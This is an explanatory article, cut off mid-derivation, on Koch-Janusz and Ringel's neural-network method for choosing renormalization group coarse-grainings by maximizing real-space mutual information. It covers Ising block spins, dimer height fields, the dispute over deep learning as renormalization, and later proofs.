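# Koch-Janusz and Ringel's mutual-information renormalization group learned by neural networks

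## Coarse-graining and the choice of what to keep

The renormalization group (RG) is a family of methods in theoretical physics for working out how a system with very many parts behaves at large scales. The variables that specify the system's state are called its degrees of freedom. In a magnet, these are the magnetic moments of the atoms. A physicist using RG replaces the variables with a smaller set that summarizes them, works out the laws that the new variables obey, and repeats the process. The replacement step is called coarse-graining. A coarse-grained description of a magnet might keep one average moment for every few thousand atoms.

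Coarse-graining requires choosing how to summarize each small patch of a system. For a simple magnet, the local average is an obvious and good guess. In less familiar systems, a good summary is hard to guess, and a bad one makes the next-level description too complicated for the following step to be carried out. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017; published in Nature Physics in 2018), Koch-Janusz and Ringel proposed a way to automate the choice. They train a neural network on sample configurations of the system until it converts each patch into the summary that carries the most information about the distant rest of the system. The training maximizes a quantity called real-space mutual information (RSMI). "Real-space" means that the patches are regions of ordinary space, whereas the other main branch of RG works with wavelengths.

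### The Ising model and its block spins

The standard test case is the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. Each site of a lattice has a spin s of +1 or −1, and the energy, given by a function called the Hamiltonian, is lower when neighbouring spins agree. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K Σ s_i s_j), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and K is the interaction strength divided by the temperature. K is therefore large when the system is cold.

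On a square lattice, most of the spins line up only below a critical temperature T_c, about 2.27 in units of the interaction strength. The corresponding critical coupling is K_c = ½ ln(1+√2) ≈ 0.4407. At T_c, the lattice has aligned patches of every size, and correlations extend over all distances. Close to T_c, the correlation length (roughly, the distance over which spins still vary together) grows as |T − T_c|^−ν, where the critical exponent ν is exactly 1 for this model. Exponents matter because very different systems share them. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* that the Ising model describes a liquid turning to gas as well as it describes a magnet. Most of the microscopic detail therefore doesn't affect the large-scale behaviour, and a good coarse-graining should discard it.

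In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested coarse-graining with block spins, which means dividing the lattice into blocks, say 2×2, and replacing each block with a single new spin. Two rules for setting the new spin are common. Decimation keeps one spin of the block and drops the others. The majority rule gives the new spin the value that most spins in the block have, with ties broken at random.

Either rule determines the energy function of the new spins. For each arrangement of block spins, one adds up the probabilities of all the original configurations that lead to it, and the logarithm of the total gives the effective Hamiltonian (up to a sign and a constant). In the simplest case, this has the same form as the original with a different coupling K′. One RG step is then a map from K to K′, and repeating it produces the RG flow. A coupling that the map leaves unchanged is a fixed point. For the square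 lattice, the critical coupling separates slightly hotter systems, which flow towards complete disorder, from slightly colder ones, which flow towards complete order. The rate at which nearby systems move away from the critical fixed point gives ν.

There are usually many couplings, so the flow runs through a space of many dimensions. Near a fixed point, some small changes to the Hamiltonian grow from step to step and others shrink. Each change adds a local quantity, called an operator, to the energy, and the operator is relevant if its influence grows. Efrati and colleagues express this condition using the operator's scaling dimension x, which determines how fast its correlations decay with distance at the critical point. When a step stretches the unit of length by a factor b, the operator's coupling changes by a factor b^(d−x), where d is the dimension of space, so the operator is relevant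 if x is less than d. The two-dimensional Ising model has two relevant operators, the spin, with x = 1/8, and the local energy, with x = 1. Changing the temperature adds the local energy operator, so a small deviation from T_c doubles whenever the unit of length doubles, which corresponds to ν = 1.

### Why no fixed rule suits every system

Decimation works perfectly on a one-dimensional chain of Ising spins. MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, gives the calculation, which is short. Drop every second spin. A dropped spin s sits between two kept neighbours, σ₁ and σ₂, and summing over its two values gives

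Σ exp[K s(σ₁ + σ₂)] = 2 cosh[K(σ₁ + σ₂)].

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the neighbours agree and 2 if they disagree. A single coupling between σ₁ and σ₂ can reproduce any two such numbers, so the kept spins again form a chain with nearest-neighbour interactions only, and

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Starting from K = 1, successive steps give about 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Any finite coupling shrinks to zero in this way, which is the RG explanation for why the chain has no ordered phase above zero temperature.

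The same procedure can be applied to the square lattice by dropping the spins on the black squares of a checkerboard. Each dropped spin has four kept neighbours, and summing over it gives 2 cosh[K(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄)]. All four neighbours enter on the same footing, so the expression couples every pair of them, including pairs that sit diagonally across from each other on the new lattice. As MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* shows, it also creates an interaction among all four at once. The new terms are not small. At the critical coupling, the new nearest-neighbour coupling is about 0.27, the diagonal coupling is half that, and the four-spin coupling is about −0.04. The next step starts from this more complicated Hamiltonian and produces more terms with longer range, and the number of terms keeps growing with further steps.

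Simply discarding the extra terms causes large errors. The SLAC lecture notes *The Migdal Recursion Formula* do this for illustration and get a critical coupling of 0.609 instead of the true 0.4407, and ν = 0.67 instead of 1.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel note that an RG step is exact under any coarse-graining rule if one keeps every term of the effective Hamiltonian. Averages of the new spins then equal the corresponding averages in the old system. But a poor rule produces an effective Hamiltonian that is impractical to use. A usable one contains only short-ranged terms that involve few spins each, because only then can one truncate it with little harm and go on to the next step.

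Decimation has a second defect in two dimensions, which appears when it is repeated many times. Akamatsu and Kawashima (2024), in *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps*, simulated critical lattices of up to 4096×4096 sites, coarse-grained them step by step in 2×2 blocks, and compared the results at equal final size. Under decimation, the correlation between spins at a given separation on the new lattice falls with every step, because that separation corresponds to a larger distance on the original lattice. For the Ising model, each step in theory multiplies the correlation by 2^(−1/4), so it halves after four steps. In the limit, the kept spins look independent even though the original system is critical. Under the majority rule, the correlations instead converge to a fixed curve.

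Akamatsu and Kawashima also tested votes in which some spins count for more than others. Weights of (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, ½, ½, ½) behaved like the majority rule, while (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, ½, ¼, ⅛) behaved like decimation. With (1, 1, 0, 0), breaking ties by coin flip amounts to copying one of the first two spins at random. With (1, ½, ¼, ⅛), the first spin outweighs the other three together, so the vote always copies it. Every rule on their list that failed is equivalent to copying a single spin. They know of no proof or convincing argument in the literature for why votes that depend on several spins succeed.

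On the chain, the majority rule is a worse choice than decimation. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, explain the difference by what each rule leaves free to fluctuate. Decimation fixes every second spin, so the dropped spins can only fluctuate in isolation between fixed neighbours. The majority rule fixes only the sum of each block. Fluctuations that leave the sums unchanged can then extend over several blocks, and they generate couplings between distant block spins. Even in two dimensions, the majority rule introduces couplings between more distant neighbours. In the approximate calculation for a triangular lattice described in the MIT notes, two such couplings already appear at second order in the expansion.

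So the best rule depends on the system, and Lenggenhager and colleagues conclude that physicists should design the transformation for the problem at hand. Ising spins at least leave few choices, because the block variable is again a spin. In other systems the useful large-scale variables look nothing like the microscopic ones, and finding them has sometimes taken a chain of mathematical mappings to a better-understood model. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, describe RG practice in unfamiliar systems as "fraught with ad hoc choices". A criterion computable for any system would remove much of the guesswork. The requirement that the effective Hamiltonian be simple is hard to turn into such a criterion, because simplicity can be measured in several ways, and each requires finding the effective Hamiltonian first.

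### Mutual information

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion uses a quantity from information theory. The mutual information of two random variables X and Y measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X:Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. Equivalently, I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where the entropy H(X) is the standard measure of uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural.

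Take two fair spins, each up half the time, whose correlation is 0.5. They agree with probability 0.75. An observer who knows nothing has one full bit of uncertainty about the first spin. After seeing the second spin, the observer can guess that the first one matches it and be right three times in four, which leaves

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

The two spins, which have a correlation of 0.5, therefore share about 0.19 bits. The shared information drops quickly as the correlation weakens, to about 0.007 bits at a correlation of 0.1.

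Mutual information has two advantages over correlation for this purpose. It detects every kind of statistical dependence, including kinds that leave the correlation coefficient at zero. It also does not depend on how the values are labelled. A correlation of −0.5 gives the same 0.19 bits as a correlation of +0.5, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel point out that any reversible relabelling or scrambling of the original variables does not change the optimum. A criterion for what matters physically should not depend on the physicist's choice of notation.

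### The objective

To apply the idea, Koch-Janusz and Ringel divide the system into regions. The block V is the small patch to be summarized. Around it lies a shell, the buffer B, and beyond the shell is the environment E. A coarse-graining rule is a conditional probability P(H|V): given the state of the block, it fixes the odds for each value of the new coarse-grained variable H, which may be one spin or a few. Decimation and the majority rule are two such rules among a continuum of others. The objective is then

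choose P(H|V) so as to maximize I(H:E).

The reasoning is that RG is meant to keep the variables that govern long-distance behaviour, and these should be the ones that carry the most information about the system at large. Fluctuations confined to the block carry none. Formally, this is a version of the information bottleneck, a method of compressing data while keeping what it reveals about a chosen second variable, here the environment. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) instead trains a network to minimize the mutual information among the variables that the RG step discards, a principle that earlier work had shown to be equivalent.

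The method depends on the buffer between the block and the environment. Suppose one spin in the block always matches a partner just outside it, and the pair is uncorrelated with everything else. Suppose also that the block's overall magnetization has a correlation of 0.5 with some distant region. If the environment began at the edge of the block, copying the paired spin would capture one bit of mutual information, while tracking the magnetization would capture only about 0.19 bits (treating both as up-or-down variables). Maximization would select the paired spin, which has no influence at large scales. A buffer that contains the partner reduces the paired spin's mutual information with the environment to zero, so maximization selects the magnetization instead. Real systems are seldom this extreme, but nearby spins nearly always correlate more strongly than distant ones, and without a buffer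 those short-range correlations would dominate the mutual information.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel make the buffer about as wide as the block. Gökmen and colleagues treat its width as an adjustable parameter. With a wider buffer, a feature must matter over longer distances to count. Lenggenhager and colleagues add a fourth region, an outer part of the system that they ignore to save computation, though in principle it belongs to the environment.

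Two bounds limit how much any rule can achieve. The first is

I(H:E) ≤ H(H),

where the H outside the brackets stands for entropy and the one inside for the coarse-grained variable. In words, the summary cannot share more information with the environment than it holds in total. If H is a single up-or-down spin, the ceiling is one bit. The second bound is

I(H:E) ≤ I(V:E).

The summary cannot carry more information about the environment than the block did, because it depends on the environment only through the block. A rule that reaches this bound compresses the block without losing any long-range information, and the effective Hamiltonian then provably stays short-ranged. Often the summary can hold too little information to reach the bound. A 2×2 block has 16 possible states, and if it shares more than one bit with its environment, a single spin cannot carry all of that information, so the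 best rule is the one that loses the least of it.

The objective does not refer to magnetization, order or any other physical concept. The input is a set of sample configurations with no labels for important features or phases, so Koch-Janusz's *Machine Learning and the Real-Space Renormalization Group* describes the algorithm as unsupervised. "Relevant" means informative about what lies beyond the buffer. People still choose the block size, the buffer width, and the number and type of coarse-grained variables before the optimization starts. If they choose one binary spin per block, the method returns the best binary spin, even where two spins or a continuous variable would have worked better.

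## The 2018 algorithm and what it learned

The number of possible rules P(H|V) grows so fast with block size that they can all be searched only in the smallest systems. Koch-Janusz and Ringel therefore consider only the rules that a small restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, can represent, and they train its weights to find the best one. Two more restricted Boltzmann machines model the data.

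### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probability model with two layers of units, each of which is 0 or 1. The visible units v_i hold the data, such as the spins in a patch of lattice, and the hidden units h_j respond to patterns in the data. Each joint configuration has an energy

E(v,h) = −Σ a_i v_i − Σ b_j h_j − Σ v_i θ_ij h_j

and a probability proportional to exp(−E), just as in a physical system. The weight θ_ij couples visible unit i to hidden unit j, and the biases a_i and b_j make single units more or less likely to be on. "Restricted" means that units in the same layer have no connections to each other. As *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) explains, this makes sampling efficient. Once the visible units have their values, the hidden units are independent of one another:

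P(h_j = 1 | v) = 1 / [1 + exp(−b_j − Σ_i v_i θ_ij)].

A program can sample the whole hidden layer at once, then the whole visible layer, and keep alternating. The energy has only pairwise terms, but summing over the hidden units produces interactions among many visible units, so an RBM can model complicated data.

Standard training adjusts the weights until the distribution p of the visible units matches the distribution q of the data. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)], which is zero only when the two agree. Training reduces the divergence by raising θ_ij if v_i and h_j are on together more often when real data set the visible units than when the model runs freely, and lowering θ_ij in the opposite case. The free-running average is hard to compute exactly because the sum covers every configuration, and 100 units have 2^100 of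 them. Contrastive divergence approximates this average by starting from a real configuration, drawing the hidden units, redrawing the visible and then the hidden units, and treating the result as a sample from the model. This method works well in practice, though according to de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, it does not follow the gradient of any function.

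### Three machines and an approximation

The algorithm takes configurations from a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates random states of the system with the right probabilities. It cuts a block and its environment out of each configuration and discards the buffer between them. To save computation, it uses a window only three times as wide as the block, so for a 2×2 block the environment is the outer part of a 6×6 square.

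Contrastive divergence trains one RBM to model the joint distribution P(V,E) and another to model P(V). A third RBM, with weights Λ, has the block V as its visible layer and the coarse-grained variables H as its hidden layer. Its conditional distribution of the hidden units given the visible ones is the coarse-graining rule P(H|V). This RBM is trained only to raise I(H:E), so it does not have to model the data.

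The probability P(E) in the formula for mutual information does not depend on Λ. Dropping it leaves a simpler quantity,

A_Λ = Σ P(E,H) log [P(E,H) / P(H)],

which equals the mutual information minus the entropy of the environment, a fixed number. The fraction inside the logarithm is P(E|H), the probability of an environment given the summary, and the two data models make it computable. Let ΔE be the joint model's energy for block and environment together, minus the block model's energy for the block alone. Then, up to a constant,

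log P(E|H) = log ⟨exp(−ΔE)⟩,

where the angle brackets average over block configurations, weighted by their probability given the summary H. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then make the approximation

log ⟨exp(−ΔE)⟩ ≈ ⟨−ΔE⟩.

A few rare configurations with very low ΔE can dominate an average of exponentials, which makes it much harder to estimate by sampling than a plain average. Koch-Janusz and Ringel settled for a rough estimate from two samples, taken after 126 warm-up steps.

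The approximation is biased because its right-hand side never exceeds the left. For small fluctuations, the gap is about half the variance of ΔE. If −ΔE is +1 or −1 with equal odds, for example, the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is about 0.43. The gap vanishes only if the summary determines ΔE. The approximate A_Λ is therefore too low for rules that leave ΔE uncertain, and the rule that maximizes it may not maximize the true mutual information. Because of this, the case for the algorithm depends heavily on tests in systems where physicists already know the right answer.

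Each training step uses a batch of 800 samples to estimate how A_Λ changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights. Training runs for 2,000 passes through the data. Koch-Janusz and Ringel advise deriving the gradient formulas by hand because the weights enter partly through the accept-or-reject thresholds of the sampling, and automatic differentiation would usually return zero for that part.

To produce data for the next round, the program tiles every configuration with blocks and draws each block's coarse-grained variables from the trained rule, P(H|V). With one variable per 2×2 block, a 128×128 lattice becomes 64×64. The program then trains all three machines from scratch on these smaller configurations, so the rule can change from one scale to the next.

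### Block spins and the Ising flow

For a 2×2 block of the two-dimensional Ising model and a single hidden unit, training gave four equal weights. These weights define Kadanoff's block spin with a soft majority rule. If each weight were 2 and the bias −4, for instance, the new spin would be up with probability 0.98 when all four spins are up, 0.88 when three are, and 0.5 when two are. Larger weights bring the rule closer to a strict majority vote with random tie-breaking.

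With four hidden units for the same four spins, each unit coupled to a different spin, as it should when there are enough units to represent every spin. One unit was reversed, up when its spin was down. Reversing a unit doesn't change the mutual information, so anyone who uses several variables per block has to align their signs afterwards, for example by comparing correlations.

On blocks of 4×4 and 6×6 spins, the single filter no longer weighted all spins equally, and the large weights were on the edge of the block. In a system with short-range interactions, only the edge spins have neighbours outside the block, so the interior can influence the environment only through them. Koch-Janusz and Ringel argue that with as many hidden units as edge spins, the best rule is to copy the edge exactly. Uniform block averaging is therefore not the best rule in general, even for the Ising model, though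 a 2×2 block has no interior spins to weight differently.

The quantitative test started from 128×128 lattices, with 5,000 samples at each temperature. To follow the RG flow, Koch-Janusz and Ringel needed the effective temperature of the coarse-grained lattices. They calibrated a "thermometer" by recording how A_Λ varies with temperature on the original lattices, then used the values of A_Λ on the coarse-grained lattices to read off their temperatures. A second thermometer, based on correlations between spins, gave similar results. The paper reports up to four RG steps from 128×128 down to 16×16, a range with four lattice sizes but three halvings.

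Systems that started below T_c became effectively colder with each step, and systems that started above it became hotter. The temperature separating the two groups gave T_c to within 1%. All the starting temperatures were within about 3% of the true value, so this was more a check on the direction of the flow than a blind search for T_c. From the rate at which the hotter systems moved away from T_c, Koch-Janusz and Ringel estimated ν ≈ 1.0 ± 0.15, which agrees with the exact value of 1 and excludes the 0.67 obtained by decimating and discarding the extra couplings. However, describing each lattice by a single temperature does not show how many other couplings the effective Hamiltonian contains. The lattice was the largest their Python code could handle in reasonable time, a limit that the much faster 2021 algorithm relaxed.

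### Dimers and electric fields

As a harder test, Koch-Janusz and Ringel chose the dimer model, whose large-scale variables are not dimers. A dimer occupies a link between two neighbouring sites of a square lattice, and every site must belong to exactly one dimer. All arrangements that satisfy this constraint are equally probable, so the model's long-range correlations come from the constraint alone.

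A known mathematical mapping reveals the large-scale variables. Colour the sites black and white like a checkerboard, and give each square face of the lattice a height. On an anticlockwise walk around a black site, the height rises by 1 at each empty link and falls by 3 at a dimer. Around a white site, the signs are reversed. Every site touches three empty links and one dimer, so the changes add up to zero over a full circuit and the heights are consistent. On large scales, the probability of a height field h is governed by

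S = ∫ (∇h)² d²x,

which has the form of the energy of an electric field, with the slope ∇h as the field. An RG step should keep the slowly varying part of this field.

In a staggered arrangement, parallel dimers shift by one site from each column to the next, like bricks in a wall, and the height climbs steadily in one direction, which corresponds to a uniform field. In a columnar arrangement, the dimers line up side by side, the height only goes up and down locally, and the average field is zero.

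Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added spins to the vertices and faces of the lattice as a distraction. They coupled the spins strongly in pairs, so that the two spins in a pair nearly always agreed, but did not couple the pairs to the dimers or to each other. The pairs formed a conspicuous regular pattern with no effect at large scales.

The algorithm received samples of this combined system, with no information about heights or fields. For an 8×8 block and two hidden units, the weights formed staggered patterns. One unit responded to the vertical field E_y and the other to the sum E_x + E_y, so the two units together determine both components of the field. With four hidden units, the additional filters were again sums and differences of the two components. The weights on the paired spins were close to zero in every case.

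These filters spread evenly over the block, while the Ising filters for large blocks concentrate on the edge. Koch-Janusz and Ringel attribute the difference to the constraint. The dimers directly give only the slope of the height field. Summing the slopes across a block gives the height difference between its opposite edges, so evenly spread weights on the dimers measure the height at the edge.

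### The same data with a different objective

The control experiment trained an ordinary RBM on the same dimers and paired spins, using contrastive divergence solely to model the data. With few hidden units, the RBM learned the spin pairs. A hidden unit that couples two paired spins improves the model by up to one bit per configuration, while the dimers form many different textures that are hard to capture with a few filters. Additional units picked up extended dimer patterns only when there were already enough hidden units for all the pairs, and these patterns looked more like the columnar arrangement, which has zero average field.

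An RG step that used the small RBM's hidden units would discard the entire dimer model and keep a set of unrelated spin pairs. Since the data and the type of network were the same, the difference comes from the training objective. The experiment refutes the general claim that a network trained to model its data will find the variables that matter at large scales. Because the pairs were included deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training fails this way.

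### The dispute over deep learning as RG

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, had made a claim of this kind. They start from a version of RG due to Kadanoff, in which a function T(v,h) ties the original spins v to new spins h. The effective Hamiltonian of the new spins follows from

exp(−H_RG[h]) = Σ_v exp(T(v,h) − H[v]),

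and an exact step requires Σ_h exp T(v,h) = 1 for every v. Mehta and Schwab set T equal to H[v] minus the energy function of an RBM. The right-hand side then becomes, up to normalization, the RBM's own distribution of hidden units. The hidden layer thus obeys the RG Hamiltonian, and the step is exact if the RBM fits the data perfectly.

They supported this by training a stack of RBMs, with layers of 1600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on 40×40 Ising lattices slightly above the critical temperature. Hidden units came to depend on compact blocks of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer as in Kadanoff's scheme. Nothing in the network specified which spins were neighbours, but a penalty on the weights pushed each unit to connect to few others.

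Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, because coarse-graining makes sense only once someone has specified what to predict. For example, temperature is a good summary of a liquid for predicting whether it will burn a finger, but without such a question, nothing in the molecules' positions and momenta singles it out. An early version of the paper also contained a counterexample to the mapping, a transformation that preserves the free energy but not the original distribution. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that preserving the free energy isn't enough, but replied that the counterexample violates the condition on T, which is stronger.

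That reply saves the equations, but it does not show that trained networks perform useful coarse-graining. When the fit is perfect, exp T(v,h) is the conditional probability P(h|v), and the condition is just that probabilities sum to one. Decimation, the majority rule and a rule that tracks an irrelevant spin pair all meet it, so the mapping gives no reason for training to choose a good rule over a bad one. De Mello Koch and colleagues also found that the equations Mehta and Schwab match do not determine the joint distribution of v and h. Even a distribution in which the hidden units are independent of the visible ones can satisfy them.

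In their experiments with RBMs trained on the Ising model, hidden units correlated with local patches of spins, much as block spins do. Configurations that the trained RBM generated reproduced the scaling dimension of the spin, 1/8, but not that of the local energy, 1, which depends on finer structure. Ordinary training therefore captures the most relevant operator in the Ising model, but the dimer control shows that it does not do so in every system.

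Koch-Janusz and Ringel disagree with both camps. They argue that a neural network is not fully specified without its objective, and both camps had assumed KL divergence or something like it. Lin and colleagues are right that this objective does not generally lead to RG, but one can choose another. RSMI also meets the demand for a prediction target without human labelling, because the environment serves as the label.

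Later authors have mostly treated the link as a partial analogy. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, point out that the formal correspondence holds for any hierarchical probability model and does not explain how networks learn. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes summing over an RBM's hidden units as an RG procedure, except that the sum has no built-in relation to a change of lattice spacing.

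Ringel's recent work also starts from the missing notion of scale. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) write that there is no precise or standard definition of scale in data or models, or of how to coarse-grain them. They supply one for a class of weakly nonlinear networks by splitting the network's output into components and removing those that are hardest to learn. This gives a theory of how error falls as the training set grows. The theory uses RG to analyse trained networks and does not require the networks to perform RG on their inputs.

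*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The researchers grouped 500 neurons into 250 blocks using their own rule and fitted an RG flow to the results. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) raises the question of whether RG plays an active part in the late phase of training, when networks become simpler, but does not settle it.

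Among networks in ordinary use, diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are perhaps the best candidate for RG-like behaviour. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, count them among the clearest examples, though they do not consider the parallel exact. *A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned through Path Integrals* (2026) gives one reason. Standard diffusion damps coarse and fine detail at the same rate, so its intermediate states do not correspond to a definite scale. Adding a term that smooths fine detail faster makes them do so. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* instead builds RG into the objective. On a one-dimensional Gaussian model, its network learned the classical decimation rule from data alone.

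## Why maximizing mutual information finds the right variables

The 2018 tests could not show that the objective works in general. Koch-Janusz and Ringel co-wrote two later papers that give it theoretical support. Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that a rule which keeps all of a block's information about the environment does not lengthen the range of interactions. In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020), Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues showed that at a critical point, the information that survives a wide buffer is carried by the most relevant operator.

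### Perfect capture keeps interactions short

The proof is easiest to follow on a chain, with blocks long enough that only neighbouring blocks interact. The two neighbours of a block V₀ are the buffer, and E_L and E_R are the parts of the environment to the left and right. The proof starts from the assumption that the coarse-grained variable H₀ reaches the upper bound, so that I(H₀:E) = I(V₀:E), and has five steps.

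1. Given H₀, the full block adds no information about the environment, because I(V₀:E|H₀) = I(V₀:E) − I(H₀:E) = 0. Here I(X:Y|Z) is the conditional mutual information, the information that X and Y still share once Z is known. It follows that P(E|H₀) = P(E|V₀) for every block configuration compatible with H₀.
2. Interactions are short-ranged, so the two sides can influence each other only through the block. Given V₀, they are independent: P(E_L,E_R|V₀) = P(E_L|V₀) P(E_R|V₀).
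3. Together, these two facts make the sides independent given H₀ alone: P(E_L,E_R|H₀) = P(E_L|H₀) P(E_R|H₀).
4. The rule treats each block separately, and separate processing cannot make independent variables dependent. The coarse-grained variables beyond the buffer on the left are therefore independent of those on the right, given H₀.
5. The logarithm of a product is a sum. After summing over the two buffer variables, the effective Hamiltonian splits into a part for the left and a part for the right, each involving H₀. A direct coupling across H₀ would spoil this split, unless the sum over the buffer happened to cancel it exactly.

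Since V₀ could be any block, the new chain has only nearest-neighbour interactions, as the old one did. In more dimensions, Lenggenhager and colleagues cut the lattice into parallel layers of blocks and apply the same argument to a layer. They must also assume that perfect capture by each block amounts to perfect capture by the whole layer, which they consider reasonable for short-ranged interactions, at least when all directions are equivalent.

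Capturing all the mutual information is a demanding condition. Bertoni and Renes (2021) point out in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* that if a coarse-graining step loses no mutual information, some random map can undo it and recover the original probability distribution. Physicists do not normally expect RG steps to be reversible. If the block variable has to be a single spin, usually no rule meets the condition.

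Even decimation of the Ising chain fails to capture all the mutual information between a block and its environment when each block has two spins and the rule keeps the left one, because the dropped spin is closer to the right-hand environment and carries extra information about it. For K = 0.1 and a buffer of one spin on each side, the formulas of Lenggenhager and colleagues give a retained share of only about one half. Yet the effective Hamiltonian is exactly nearest-neighbour, so perfect capture is sufficient but not necessary for short-ranged interactions. Decimation is lossless for a patch that keeps both end spins and drops only interior ones. In *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, Chen (2026) lists decimation of the chain as a standard example of an "ideal" RG, in which every step preserves correlations in this sense.

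### What happens when some information is lost

Lenggenhager and colleagues have no general proof that a rule that retains more information, though not all of it, gives a simpler Hamiltonian, which is the question that matters in practice. They checked it on the Ising chain, where they could calculate both the information retained and the simplicity of the Hamiltonian for a whole family of rules.

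They used blocks of two spins and set the block spin h with probability

P(h|v₁,v₂) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2h(λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂))].

A large λ₁ with λ₂ = 0 gives decimation, and two large equal weights give the majority rule. The mutual information has an exact formula, while the effective couplings come from an expansion in powers of the coupling between blocks. This expansion converges well for a chain at high temperature, and the comparison uses K = 0.1.

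Among rules with large weights, the retained information peaked at decimation. At the peak, the next-nearest-neighbour and four-spin couplings vanished relative to the nearest-neighbour coupling. As the weights moved away from decimation, the information fell and these two couplings appeared.

To lowest order in the expansion, the extra next-nearest-neighbour coupling is proportional to the correlation that remains between the two spins of a block once h is fixed. That correlation is zero for decimation. For the majority rule at K = 0.1, it makes the next-nearest-neighbour coupling about 2% as large as the nearest-neighbour one.

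Rules that retain different amounts of information can give equally simple effective Hamiltonians. In a block of three spins, copying the middle spin gives the same effective Hamiltonian as copying an end spin but retains less information, because the middle spin is further from the environment. The four-spin coupling also vanishes for some rules that retain less information. Lenggenhager and colleagues therefore claim only that maximizing RSMI is sufficient for a good rule, and a single spin chain at high temperature is limited evidence for that general claim.

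Lenggenhager and colleagues extended the analysis to disordered systems, in which the couplings vary randomly from place to place. Coarse-graining usually makes neighbouring couplings statistically dependent even if they started independent, which complicates every later step. For one-dimensional systems, they proved that a rule with perfect capture creates no such dependence across a block. The rule also remains perfect if the couplings change anywhere beyond the buffer. They then took a 16-spin chain with some couplings missing at random and computed the new couplings for every possible arrangement. Under decimation, which again retained the most information, neighbouring couplings were independent.

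### Short-range information and the size of new couplings

Bertoni and Renes do have a bound for partial capture, but it concerns a different quantity. Let B_L and B_R be the spins immediately to the left and right of a block in a chain, and let B be the two together. For any coarse-graining rule,

I(B_L:B_R|H) ≤ I(V:B) − I(H:B).

The left-hand side measures how strongly the two neighbours depend on each other once H is fixed, so a small value means a weak direct coupling across the block. The right-hand side is the information about the neighbours that the rule loses. Preserving information about the spins next to the block therefore suppresses new couplings, but RSMI excludes those spins by design.

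The two objectives are related because all influence between the block and the distant environment passes through the neighbouring spins, so I(H:E) can never exceed I(H:B). Raising the RSMI thus raises a lower limit on the short-range information. Bertoni and Renes treat finding the variables that matter at long distances and keeping the Hamiltonian simple as separate aims. How often the same rule is best for both is an open question.

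They tested their criterion on 2×2 blocks of the two-dimensional Ising model by trying all 65,536 deterministic rules for reducing a block to one spin. Decimation was best above about 2.8 times the critical temperature but did poorly near the critical point. Between 2.8 and 1.6 times the critical temperature, the best rule was a majority vote with one designated spin breaking ties. From 1.6 times down to the critical temperature, the best rule was a majority vote that always resolves ties in the same direction.

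Random tie-breaking was never optimal because mutual information is a convex function of the rule, so a random mixture of two rules cannot beat the better of the two. The same holds for RSMI, so some deterministic rule always does at least as well as the soft majority vote that the 2018 algorithm learned.

### Decimation in one dimension, majority rule in two

Decimation is the better choice for the chain, while the 2018 algorithm learned equal weights for 2×2 blocks on the square lattice. Lenggenhager and colleagues explain the difference using models with only a few spins.

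The one-dimensional model has a block of two spins, v₁ and v₂, and an environment of two spins, e₁ on the left and e₂ on the right. In the simplest case, v₁ always equals e₁, v₂ always equals e₂, and the two pairs are independent. Keeping v₁ then retains exactly one bit about the environment, the value of e₁.

The sum v₁ + v₂ equals 2, 0 or −2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so it carries 1.5 bits about the environment, more than decimation does. But the block spin has only two values, so it cannot represent all three values of the sum. A majority vote with random ties retains 0.5 bits, because it is equivalent to copying one of the two spins at random without recording which one. Always resolving ties upwards would retain 0.81 bits, still less than decimation.

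The general relation is

I(H:E) = I(V_Λ:E) − I(V_Λ:E|H),

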